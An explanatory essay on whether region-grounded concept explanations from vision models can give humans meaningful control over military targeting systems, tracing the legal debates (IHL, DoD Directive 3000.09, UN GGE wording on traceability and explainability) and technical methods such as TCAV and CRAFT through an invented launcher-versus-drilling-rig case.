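# Whether Concept-Based Explanations Can Give Humans Meaningful Control over Targeting Systems

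## The question and the terms it uses

Armed forces use automatic target recognition (ATR) software to search video, infrared or radar images for possible military targets. The software usually relies on a vision model, a neural network that takes an image and returns labels, locations or scores for what is in it. ATR is already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

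A vision model normally gives an answer without reasons. Some models can also produce an explanation that names visual features, such as "launch tubes", and marks where each one appears in the image. Many diplomats, lawyers and campaigners believe that people must keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for each use of force, a requirement known as meaningful human control. The question is how far these explanations can help meet that requirement.

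### The launcher case

In an invented case, a drone is filming the edge of a village. Its vision model draws a box around a vehicle under some trees and labels it a missile launcher. Next to the label, the screen shows two reasons, "launch tubes" and "tracked chassis". It outlines a row of long cylinders on the vehicle's back for the first and a strip of track along its side for the second. An officer has to decide whether to attack. If the label is right, the launcher may fire within minutes. But the vehicle could instead be a drilling rig, which can also run on tracks and carry a rack of steel pipes, and the people standing around it could be there to dig a well.

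The officer's screen shows a concept-based explanation, which accounts for the model's output in terms of features a person can name. The explanation is also region-grounded, because each concept comes with its part of the image. A saliency map, which is a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output, would give the officer less to work with. It might highlight the back of the vehicle, but the officer couldn't tell from it whether the cylinders, their shadow or the branches on top of them had mattered. "Launch tubes" is a claim the officer can examine by zooming in and asking whether the cylinders are tubes or pipes.

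The officer can zoom in to check whether the tubes are there, but this doesn't show whether the model used them to compute its label. It may have relied on something else, such as the kind of clearing where launchers happened to stand in its training images. Engineers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Faithfulness depends a good deal on how the system produces its explanations, and the officer cannot judge it by looking at the picture, however good the outlines are.

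### From detection to the assessment of the strike

The officer's choice comes late in a longer process. For targets that appear at short notice, US forces teach a sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In the launcher case, the drone's camera picks up an object that might matter. Analysts or software then work out where and what it is, which is when the model outputs its label. Somebody has to keep the vehicle in view from then on, because if it drives away, a different object may be at the old coordinates. Meanwhile, staff decide whether the vehicle is a lawful target, estimate the harm to people nearby, choose a weapon and seek approval. The weapon is released only after that. Finally, analysts study new images to see what it hit and what else it damaged.

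A vision model can be used at nearly every one of these steps. It can detect the vehicle, identify it, follow it from frame to frame, steer a munition in its last seconds and classify the wreckage. If the same model that mistook a rig for a launcher also classifies the wreckage, it may repeat the mistake and seem to confirm the original identification.

The label also reaches people beyond the one who first sees it. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) cite an analysis that divides the process leading to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war. They conclude that there is no single moral decision maker, and they point out that software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead people further down the chain to use force. Those people may receive the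 words "missile launcher" and a grid reference, but not the outlines.

Software's role in targeting is growing. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of internal documents.

### Who decides, and when

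Suppose the officer studies the video and the outlines, then approves or refuses this one attack. The software is then a decision-support system: it proposes or ranks targets, and a person decides on each. Now suppose instead that an hour earlier the officer set an armed drone to patrol ten kilometres of road until noon and to strike any missile launcher there. The drone reaches the village, the model outputs the same label with the same two concepts, and the drone fires. That drone is an autonomous weapon system, one that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. (A UN expert group agreed on similar wording in September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).)

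The model and its output are the same in both versions, but the person decides at a different time and with different knowledge. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish between real-time control and prior control. An officer with real-time control can have the whole context, but perhaps no time to think about it. Prior control allows time to think, but an officer who draws a line on the map at 11:00 does not know that a well crew will be standing on it at 11:30. The researchers recommend settling as much as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. They also admit that the border between the two is blurred. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made at launch, but it is harder to say the same of an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat.

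The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, identify and rank candidate targets, and even decide when to fire. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. The drone is therefore autonomous under the directive if it is ordered to strike any launcher on the road, however carefully the officer set the limits.

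The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapon systems. If the drone over the village carries no weapon and passes its label to an artillery battery, the drone falls outside the policy, even though its label may affect who is killed. CSIS wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets on its own, including software that directs other weapons. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 text may not last, because the White House ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that in a memorandum of 5 June 2026.

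### Who reads the explanation

The main reader of a decision-support system's explanation is the operator, who sees it before the attack and may have very little time to read it. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An explanation could reduce this bias by giving the operator something specific to question. It could also make the bias worse, because two neat outlines look like evidence that somebody has already done the checking. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported critics' warning at a hearing in Washington that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that if a system hands a person a decision without the time or information to make it, that person was never in control and ends up as the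 scapegoat for the designers' faults.

With an autonomous weapon, nobody reads an explanation between the label and the strike, so explanations can only be useful earlier or later. Before deployment, testers can run the model on thousands of images and look at the concepts behind its errors. If the model repeatedly detects "launch tubes" on drilling rigs, they can fix it or restrict its use. A commander who knows about the weakness can keep the drone away from drilling sites. After a bad strike, an investigator can check which concepts the model detected in the image, if the system stored the explanation with the frame.

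These readers want different things. The officer wants to know about this vehicle immediately. A tester wants to find patterns across many vehicles and can wait an hour for an explanation to be computed. The investigator needs an unaltered record, including in the decision-support version of the case. The Department of Defense requires technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel", a phrase broad enough to cover all three.

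### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that bear directly on the officer's choice.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The two concepts help most with this rule, because tubes and tracks are evidence of what the vehicle is.

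Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Neither concept bears on that. The officer needs to know who is in the nearest houses, how large the blast will be and how much this launcher matters to the battle. Even with those facts, there is no formula. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaign organisation Article 36, argues that nobody can explain where the tipping point lies and that finding it takes a moral judgement. Van Diggelen and colleagues give an example from Afghanistan, where fighters shoot at US soldiers from the roof of an apartment building that may or may not have families in it. The soldiers already know who is shooting, so a better recognition model would not help them choose between shelling the building, entering it and withdrawing.

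The rule of precautions governs conduct before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and they must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An explanation could raise the standard for verification. Once the screen shows "launch tubes" with an outline, and there are thirty seconds to spare, it is hard to argue that looking closely at the cylinders was infeasible.

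Legal review happens much earlier and covers the weapon rather than a single attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined it to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare could be used lawfully. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A reviewer would have to examine how the launcher model behaves everywhere the state intends to use it.

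### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The campaign organisation Article 36 takes its name from that provision, and its April 2013 paper is the usual starting point for the phrase "meaningful human control". The paper was a reply to the British government, whose ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and held that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 answered that a promise of "human control" excludes almost nothing, because some person always sets some parameters. It asked for meaningful control over individual attacks, with a human operator taking a positive action to start each one and with accountability for the outcome.

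It also called for operators and planners to have adequate information about the target area, why any specific object has been suggested as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. The second item very nearly describes the explanation on the officer's screen, but no account of the vehicle's tubes and tracks can supply the other three.

UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that people had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", which leaves unclear whether they want control over the weapon, its critical functions or each strike. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still finds too little explicit guidance on how to put the concept into practice.

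The rival American phrase is slightly older. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept those words in 2023, and CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, called them a centrepiece of the US position at the UN. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that US officials prefer "judgment" because they think "control" may suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input. The US delegation to the UN talks argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the strikes a weapon recommends might control every aspect of the weapon yet exercise little judgement. It also argued that automation can itself put human judgement into effect.

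Article 36 (2015) also used the example of a button, telling British members of parliament that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Both sides would object to an officer who glances at two outlines and clicks. They disagree about the remedy, since the Americans accept that much of the judgement can go into design, testing and limits set in advance, while Article 36 wants it in each attack. The word "appropriate" can also be read in many different ways. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify the ambiguities of the 2012 text, and gave this clause as an example.

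### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

The question about explanations contains two questions. One is whether people need explanations to have meaningful control over a targeting system. There is some reason to think they don't. Ships have long carried automatic anti-missile guns that offer no explanation for what they shoot at. Article 36 itself reported in 2013 that the argument for their lawfulness rests on the operator's understanding of how the sensor works and control over where and for how long it runs. That argument may not carry over from missiles above the open sea to vehicles at the edge of a village.

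The other question is whether explanations are sufficient. Even if the officer gets the label, the two concepts and the outlines, the explanation may be unfaithful to the model. The officer may have four seconds to read it, or may trust it too much, and it contains nothing about the houses behind the trees. If the answer to both questions is no, explanations could still be useful, as a second camera angle is. The answers may also differ between an officer who approves one strike and an officer who sets a drone to patrol a road until noon.

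## What human control and traceability require of a targeting system

Whether explanations are necessary or sufficient for meaningful human control depends on what that control requires people to know and do. Philosophers, diplomats and defence ministries have all tried to define these requirements, and they use two similar terms for different things. "Tracing" means connecting a strike to a responsible person, while "traceability" is the ability to reconstruct how a system was built and how it reached a given output, including the data and computation involved. An army can identify who is responsible for a strike without being able to reconstruct how the system reached its output, and vice versa.

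### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives an influential account of such control. It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision-making mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Someone who would stop for a good reason has this kind of control, even if no such reason comes up. The paper applies this idea to a machine together with the people who design and use it. On this account, someone far away may have control even if the person at the console does not. The paper proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

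The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. In the launcher case, the officer wants to destroy launchers because they are military, and to spare people who are digging a well. The system tracks those reasons if a change in the relevant facts would change what it does, so it should not fire if the cylinders are drill pipes. A model that identifies targets by the clearing rather than the vehicle may hit a real launcher, but it would also have hit a drilling rig in the same clearing, so the strike was not under the officer's control in this sense.

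A model could satisfy this condition without giving any explanations, but it is hard to find out whether it does. One correct label is almost no evidence of what the model would have done with a rig. Testers can try many rigs, or they can look for evidence of what the model computes. A faithful explanation would provide such evidence by showing whether the model relied on "launch tubes", which is close to the officer's own reason for attacking, or on "clearing", which is not.

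The vision model has no output for military advantage or for the number of people in the nearest house. The account allows for this, because its condition applies to the people and the machine together. The officer can respond to the well crew if approving each strike, but if the drone is patrolling the road alone, its software or the limits set at 11:00 have to account for the crew. It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. The officer, the brigade commander and the legislators behind the rules may want different things from the same drone. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took up this question in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2020), ordering reasons by how close they are to the action, from a driver's immediate intention to the general aims of a society.

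The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea again comes from Fischer and Ravizza. A driver who is too drunk to steer when the car hits someone is still responsible, because the crash traces back to a choice the driver made while sober. A commander who can no longer recall a drone is in a similar situation.

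Suppose an engineer knows the launcher model was trained on hardly any examples of drilling rigs, but regards the model as a product and never thinks about having to answer for a strike. The officer fully expects to answer for the strike but has never heard about the gap in training. Each meets half of the condition, but one person has to meet both halves. The army could fix this by teaching officers where the model fails, or by making a named engineer formally responsible for where it may be used. Outlining two concepts on a screen would help only if it taught the officer something about the model's abilities.

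### The rolling text of December 2025

Diplomats have worked on the same problem in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group decides by consensus and is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, guided its work with a "rolling text" that he revised as states' positions changed.

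The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the warning that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. Its central demand is for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Under the text, states should secure this by several means:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
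- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a bar on significant changes to the mission by the system itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets

The officer's order to the patrolling drone meets some of these requirements. It specifies a type of target, a stretch of road and an end time. But it doesn't limit the number of strikes, so a model that mistakes rigs for launchers could repeat the error all morning.

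Other parts of the text bear more directly on explanations. States may not use a system whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. They should ensure that a system's capabilities, limitations and expected effects are understood, by testing it in realistic simulations and training its operators and commanders. They should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". They must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations.

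The December text does not contain the words "traceable" or "explainable". An army could satisfy it with a launcher model that gives no reasons, as long as the army had tested the model well and strictly limited its use. The text also covers only autonomous weapon systems, so it does not cover an officer who studies the screen and approves a single strike, although that officer is the person most likely to read an explanation.

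### From "judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The wording about the human role changed in the last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains transcripts of the debates, which were made by speech-recognition software and are not official records.

The chair proposed "control and human judgement" in place of "human judgement and control". Israel's delegate said that the old phrase, presented as a single concept, could suggest that a person has to control the system continuously while it operates. Israel held that people can also exercise judgement through design, operational limits, mission planning and the decision to switch the system on. Singapore's delegate objected to a related proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system operates,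 because nobody can intervene meaningfully in what an air defence system does when missiles are seconds away. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one, Canada on condition that the text still left people to decide how much control a situation calls for.

Portugal's delegate argued that control must be inherently human. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only one part of a wider set of controls, and that the essential thing is to keep human judgement where the law requires it.

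The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to promote respect for IHL, offered what may be the most useful reading for the launcher case. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to anticipate, direct and limit a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, the officer who sends out the drone at 11:00 could still be in control when it fires at 11:30, depending on what the officer could foresee and rule out beforehand. If the model mistakes drilling rigs for launchers and the officer doesn't know it, the officer has set limits on the drone but can't anticipate what it will hit within those limits.

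The ICRC also wanted to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missile launchers. A farmhouse that fighters have moved into is military only through its use, and the fighters may have left by the time the drone arrives. The restriction would remove that risk, but it would not protect against a model that misidentifies the object.

The revised draft of 3 September kept the new word order. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, a speaker from Nottingham University complained that the word "human" no longer appeared before "control" in two paragraphs. Sri Lanka's delegate objected to the addition of "as feasible" to the paragraph on factors people should consider when exercising judgement, arguing that the phrase turned a legal duty into an operational preference.

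### The dispute over "traceable" and "explainable"

The chair circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, and later added his own suggestions. By 2 September, delegates had a subparagraph, 40(c), that included the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", which the December text had mostly not used. The subparagraph was part of the paragraph on making sure that people understand a system's capabilities and limits.

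Mexico welcomed the terms, which its delegate described as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Peru wanted a system that operates predictably and reliably and has traceable and explainable effects, and considered these properties key to complying with IHL. Australia was more guarded. Its delegate pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings, and mainly wanted a system to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Australia therefore supported a qualifier such as "adequately", as did Singapore and Japan.

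The United Kingdom's delegate, who gave the closest reading of these terms, said that none has a distinct legal meaning, though all are in wide technical use. "Traceable" generally refers to the ability to track and reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data lineage (where its data came from and what was done to them) and the decision logic behind its outputs, rather than to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. Because this is close to explainability, the UK suggested keeping only "explainable". The system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use.

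The first half of this is right. Traceability in the British sense differs from tracing in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, though the two are often confused. A complete technical record of the strike on the village could exist even if no one both understood the model and accepted responsibility for it.

A record of a targeting system's output and an explanation of that output are separate things, and an army has to provide both. Suppose a model labels an object "missile launcher", and the army stores the video frame, the exact version of the model and all its settings. An investigator can rerun the model and get the same label, but may still not know why the model gave it. Now suppose the screen showed a good explanation but nobody saved the frame. The officer understood the output at the time, but a year later nobody can check it.

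Utrecht University's delegate, who also spoke for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested avoiding the dispute by putting the substance of each word into the paragraphs where it belongs. Much of it was already there. The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated amounts to a requirement of predictability, testing and the measures against bias serve reliability, and the requirement that people understand the system covers explainability. Traceability was the least represented, so the delegate proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, good enough to recount and review how the system functioned.

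The chair's revision of 3 September moved the subparagraph to 39(c). It kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable", added "adequately" before "reliable", and removed "explainable". This was almost the reverse of the British suggestion.

When he presented the draft, the chair said that some delegations, which he did not name, did not think the terms in this paragraph were agreed terms of IHL or had a shared interpretation. Because the paragraph mattered to many others, he had reworded it to clarify what the concepts require, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session.

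Several speakers objected that afternoon. Chile recorded its concern that explainability no longer had equal standing with the other three. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots saw no reason to remove it, because it had always been among the measures that ensure people sufficiently understand how a system functions. The Nottingham speaker said the set was incomplete without the word, and defined all four terms. The definitions separate traceability from explainability, which the UK had combined. Traceability means recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability means understanding them under foreseeable conditions of use.

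The United States and Israel wanted to go further and delete 39(c). The American delegate said that measures of this kind lacked a clear link to their purpose, which should be compliance with IHL, and had a more fundamental concern about the terminology. The delegation was willing to work on the concepts but expected that to take much more time. Israel objected above all to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Türkiye was worried about "predictable" and wanted to qualify it too, since nobody can guarantee that a learning system, or a human operator, will be absolutely predictable.

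Pakistan's delegate answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, and could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland's delegate wondered how an attacker could estimate collateral damage without being able to predict a system's effects. Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Panama and Peru also defended the subparagraph. Peru added that it would want the word "explainable" restored if others wanted to reopen the text.

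Switzerland's argument is strong, but it supports only predictability. The law on proportionality depends on expected harm, and an attacker with no idea what a weapon will do cannot form an expectation. The argument does not extend to traceability or explainability. An officer could predict a system's effects from long testing without being able to explain a single output. Pakistan's argument for traceability is weaker, because courts established responsibility for unlawful attacks long before weapons had logs. It is stronger when software chose the target, since a witness then cannot explain the choice.

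### The adopted report and the Review Conference

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September. The paragraph numbers had changed again by then: hours before adoption, Türkiye's delegate referred to legal reviews as paragraph 37, according to the United Nations transcript. They had been paragraph 38 a day earlier, and the numbers of the paragraphs on responsibility had also dropped by one. The paragraph on understanding the system, formerly 39, was therefore probably 38 in the adopted report.

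The chair summarised the result the following week at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgement, and its measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the use and expected effects of these weapons "can be understood". His summary mentioned none of the four disputed words, so it is unclear whether "traceable" remained in the text after the last night of talks. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had proposed far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Human Rights Watch similarly concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

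The chair also recorded an understanding that, like the Pentagon's directive, distinguishes a particular formation from a category of target. The patrolling drone therefore counts as autonomous under the UN text too.

States considered the report at the Review Conference, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia opposed, according to the legal news service Jurist. The GGE received a mandate to elaborate an instrument on LAWS in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They can therefore still restore the words removed in September. ICRC (2026) had already called for any binding instrument to keep the existing elements and add prohibitions.

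### The American and NATO principles

Defence ministries adopted the disputed words years before diplomats argued about them. In February 2020, the US Department of Defense announced five ethical principles for AI, under which it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed and operates, and that others can inspect and audit its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

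This covers most of what the UK called life cycle and data lineage. An auditor of the launcher model could find out where its training images came from and who labelled them. It is less clear that the principle requires a record of each output, so the department could document the model thoroughly without storing any frames from the village.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies the principles to weapons that use AI, and its 2023 version adds more concrete duties. Testers must show that a system functions as anticipated in realistic conditions and against an adversary who adapts. The system must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Its interface must be readily understandable to trained operators. In the launcher case, the directive gives considerable protection against a drone that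 wanders off the road. It gives somewhat less against one that stays on the road and mistakes a rig for a launcher, since realistic testing would catch that mistake only if the tests included rigs.

In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, one of which combines "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures, and NATO or its members should have ways to verify and validate them. The pairing resembles the British view that the two ideas are closely related. It also makes it easy to claim both with evidence for only one. An ally with thorough design documents, for example, could report that it had met the principle even if no operator could explain any of the system's labels.

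The US government calls for traceable AI at home but asked the GGE to delete a subparagraph with the word in it. These positions can be consistent, because the Pentagon interprets its own principle and can change it at will. In an international text without an agreed definition, the same word might later serve as a standard by which other states and courts judge American strikes. The delegation's request for a closer link to IHL suggests this concern, although its delegate did not put it this way.

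NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024, but the 2023 wording of Directive 3000.09 may no longer reflect what the Pentagon requires. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive expired on 3 September 2026, the day of the American request in Geneva.

### Which demands are law

Much of the quarrel in Geneva was about whether a given sentence restated existing law or added to it. Sorted by legal force, the demands look like this:

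| Demand | Where it comes from | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target, avoid excessive civilian harm, call off a mistaken attack | IHL, by treaty and custom | Law |
| Review new weapons | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Law for its parties; policy in the United States |
| Investigate possible war crimes | IHL | Law, with little detail about records |
| Control and human judgement | GGE report | Not binding in itself; states dispute how far it restates IHL |
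| Understand the system's limits | GGE report, US directive | Policy, though IHL duties partly depend on it |
| Traceability and explainability | US and NATO principles | Policy |

In the GGE texts, "must" usually marks something that at least some states already owe, and "should" usually marks a recommendation. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that "must" in the final text reflects only the obligations each state already has. The December text introduced the measures on testing, training and bias with a phrase that distinguished them from states' legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for that phrase to be removed so that the measures could become law.

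Policy can still bind the people who work under it. An American programme manager who ignores Directive 3000.09 may never get approval to field the weapon, a more immediate sanction than any in the GGE report. But a villager whose well crew died in a strike cannot rely on the directive.

The distinction between law and policy is also less firm than the table suggests. No IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but the Utrecht delegate argued that it is implicitly necessary because the duties of precaution and proportionality presuppose that attackers can foresee effects. A similar argument might work for understanding a system's limits, since an officer who knows that the launcher model confuses rigs with launchers has more reason to check the label. The argument is harder to make for explainability, because the law doesn't prescribe how an attacker should verify a target,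 and a second drone or a scout on the hill might verify it better than an explanation would.

### Five tests

Concept-based explanations can be judged against five tests that cover most of these demands. A system may pass one test and fail another. For example, the army could log every frame from the village and still give the officer only four seconds to decide.

1. The output can be reconstructed. Someone who was not there can establish which image went into which version of the model, obtain the same label again and find out what it rested on, including the data used in training. For the launcher case, this means that the frame and the two concepts must survive unaltered, along with the model.

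2. The system's limits are understood. The people who approve, command and operate the system know when it tends to fail. General knowledge that AI makes mistakes is not enough. The officer has to know that this model confuses racks of steel pipe with launch tubes, or somebody with the power to keep it away from drilling sites has to know.

3. Its effects can be anticipated. Before the attack, the people responsible can foresee what the system is likely to strike, where and when, and with what harm. This matters most for the patrolling drone, because the officer has to foresee at 11:00 what the model will label as a launcher until noon.

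4. A person can make the legal judgement. Someone with the authority to refuse has enough time and information to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. For a single strike, that includes facts about the houses and the people near the vehicle. For the patrol, it means judging in advance whether the order as a whole is lawful and which circumstances should rule out a strike.

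5. Responsibility can be assigned. At least one identifiable person understood what the system could do and knew that they would have to answer for its use. If the engineer knew about the rigs and the officer knew about the responsibility, the army has failed this test, even with a perfect record of the strike.

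## How region-grounded concept explanations are made

Several kinds of software can produce the words "launch tubes" and the outline on the officer's screen. Some methods add an explanation to a finished vision model, while others require the model to compute its label from named concepts. All of them use the intermediate numbers that a model produces as it turns an image into a label.

### From pixels to a label

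A colour image enters the model as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. The model passes these numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero. The outputs, called activations, are the next layer's inputs. Software sets the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's labels match those on a set of example images.

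In a convolutional network, a common type of vision model, each layer contains many small filters. Each filter slides across the image and gives one activation at every position, producing a coarse picture called an activation map or channel. Early filters respond to edges and colours. Later ones combine these results over larger areas, and some respond to wheels, fur or faces. A vision transformer, the other common type, cuts the image into square patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. In both types, most activations correspond to a place in the image, which makes it possible to mark where a concept is.

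The last layer gives each label a score, which can be any positive or negative number. For a yes-or-no question such as "launcher or not", a function called the sigmoid turns the score s into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12.

### Concepts as directions

Suppose a layer outputs 2,048 activations for each image. These can serve as the image's coordinates in a space with 2,048 dimensions. If images with launch tubes tend to lie further along a certain direction than images without them, that direction can represent "launch tubes".

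The direction is itself a list of 2,048 numbers, a vector v. To measure how strongly the concept is present in an image with activations a, the software multiplies each number in a by the matching number in v and adds the products to get a · v. In two dimensions, for example, a = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

The directions have no names, so a person or a second model has to assign them names such as "launch tubes". The methods differ mainly in how they assign these names and how they measure a concept's effect on the label.

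### Testing a concept that a person has chosen

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept that a person wants to test. Their method is called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. For the launcher model it would work like this:

1. A tester collects pictures of launch tubes and a set of random pictures. For some of their own experiments, the researchers took just 30 images of a concept from a search engine.
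2. The software runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer.
3. It trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the tubes.
4. For each launcher image, it calculates how the launcher score h would change if the activations moved slightly along v.
5. It counts the images for which the score would rise.

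The quantity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a), the gradient, lists how quickly the score changes with each activation. The final result is a fraction:

TCAV score = launcher images with S > 0 / all launcher images

If S is positive for 340 of 400 launcher images, the TCAV score is 0.85. Only the sign of S counts, so a concept that raises every launcher's score by a tiny amount would get the maximum score of 1.0.

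Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and reject the concept unless its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The tester can also replace the random pictures with pictures of steel pipes. The resulting vector points from pipes to tubes, and the test shows whether the launcher score is sensitive to the difference. This is worth knowing before anyone sends the drone to a place where it may see steel pipes, such as a village with a drilling rig.

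TCAV describes a whole class of images and marks no regions, so it is useful to testers but not to the officer. It also tests only the concepts that testers think of. If they don't think to collect pictures of clearings, TCAV won't show that the model relies on them.

### Finding concepts automatically

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, reverse the order: software first finds recurring patterns in the activations, and a person names them afterwards. It starts with the images that the model labels "launcher", including any it labels wrongly, since the aim is to explain the model's behaviour. It cuts them into crops and records the activations in a table A, with one row for each crop. Then it looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

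A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a direction that serves as a candidate concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept one crop contains. The software chooses U and W to minimize the squared difference between A and U Wᵀ. Perhaps 25 numbers then describe each crop, instead of 2,048. Because none of these numbers is negative, concepts can only add together, not cancel out, which makes the result easier to interpret. A person looks at the crops with the most of concept 3, for example, sees cylinders and names the concept "tubes". If the crops have no clear common feature, the software can take the 10% of crops with the most of that concept and repeat the process at an earlier layer to split the concept into parts.

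To find out which concepts matter, Fel and colleagues avoid TCAV's derivatives, because gradients in neural networks are noisy. They multiply the amounts in U by random factors between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and record how the model's output Y varies. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, a measure from statistics:

importance of concept i = E[Var(Y | all factors except i)] / Var(Y)

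The numerator is the average variance that remains when every factor except concept i's stays fixed. If the index is close to zero, the output hardly depends on the concept. The last step traces each concept's amount back to the pixels and produces one heat map per concept.

One of their examples resembles the worry about the clearing. A model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and something the researchers interpreted as ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow from a drive.

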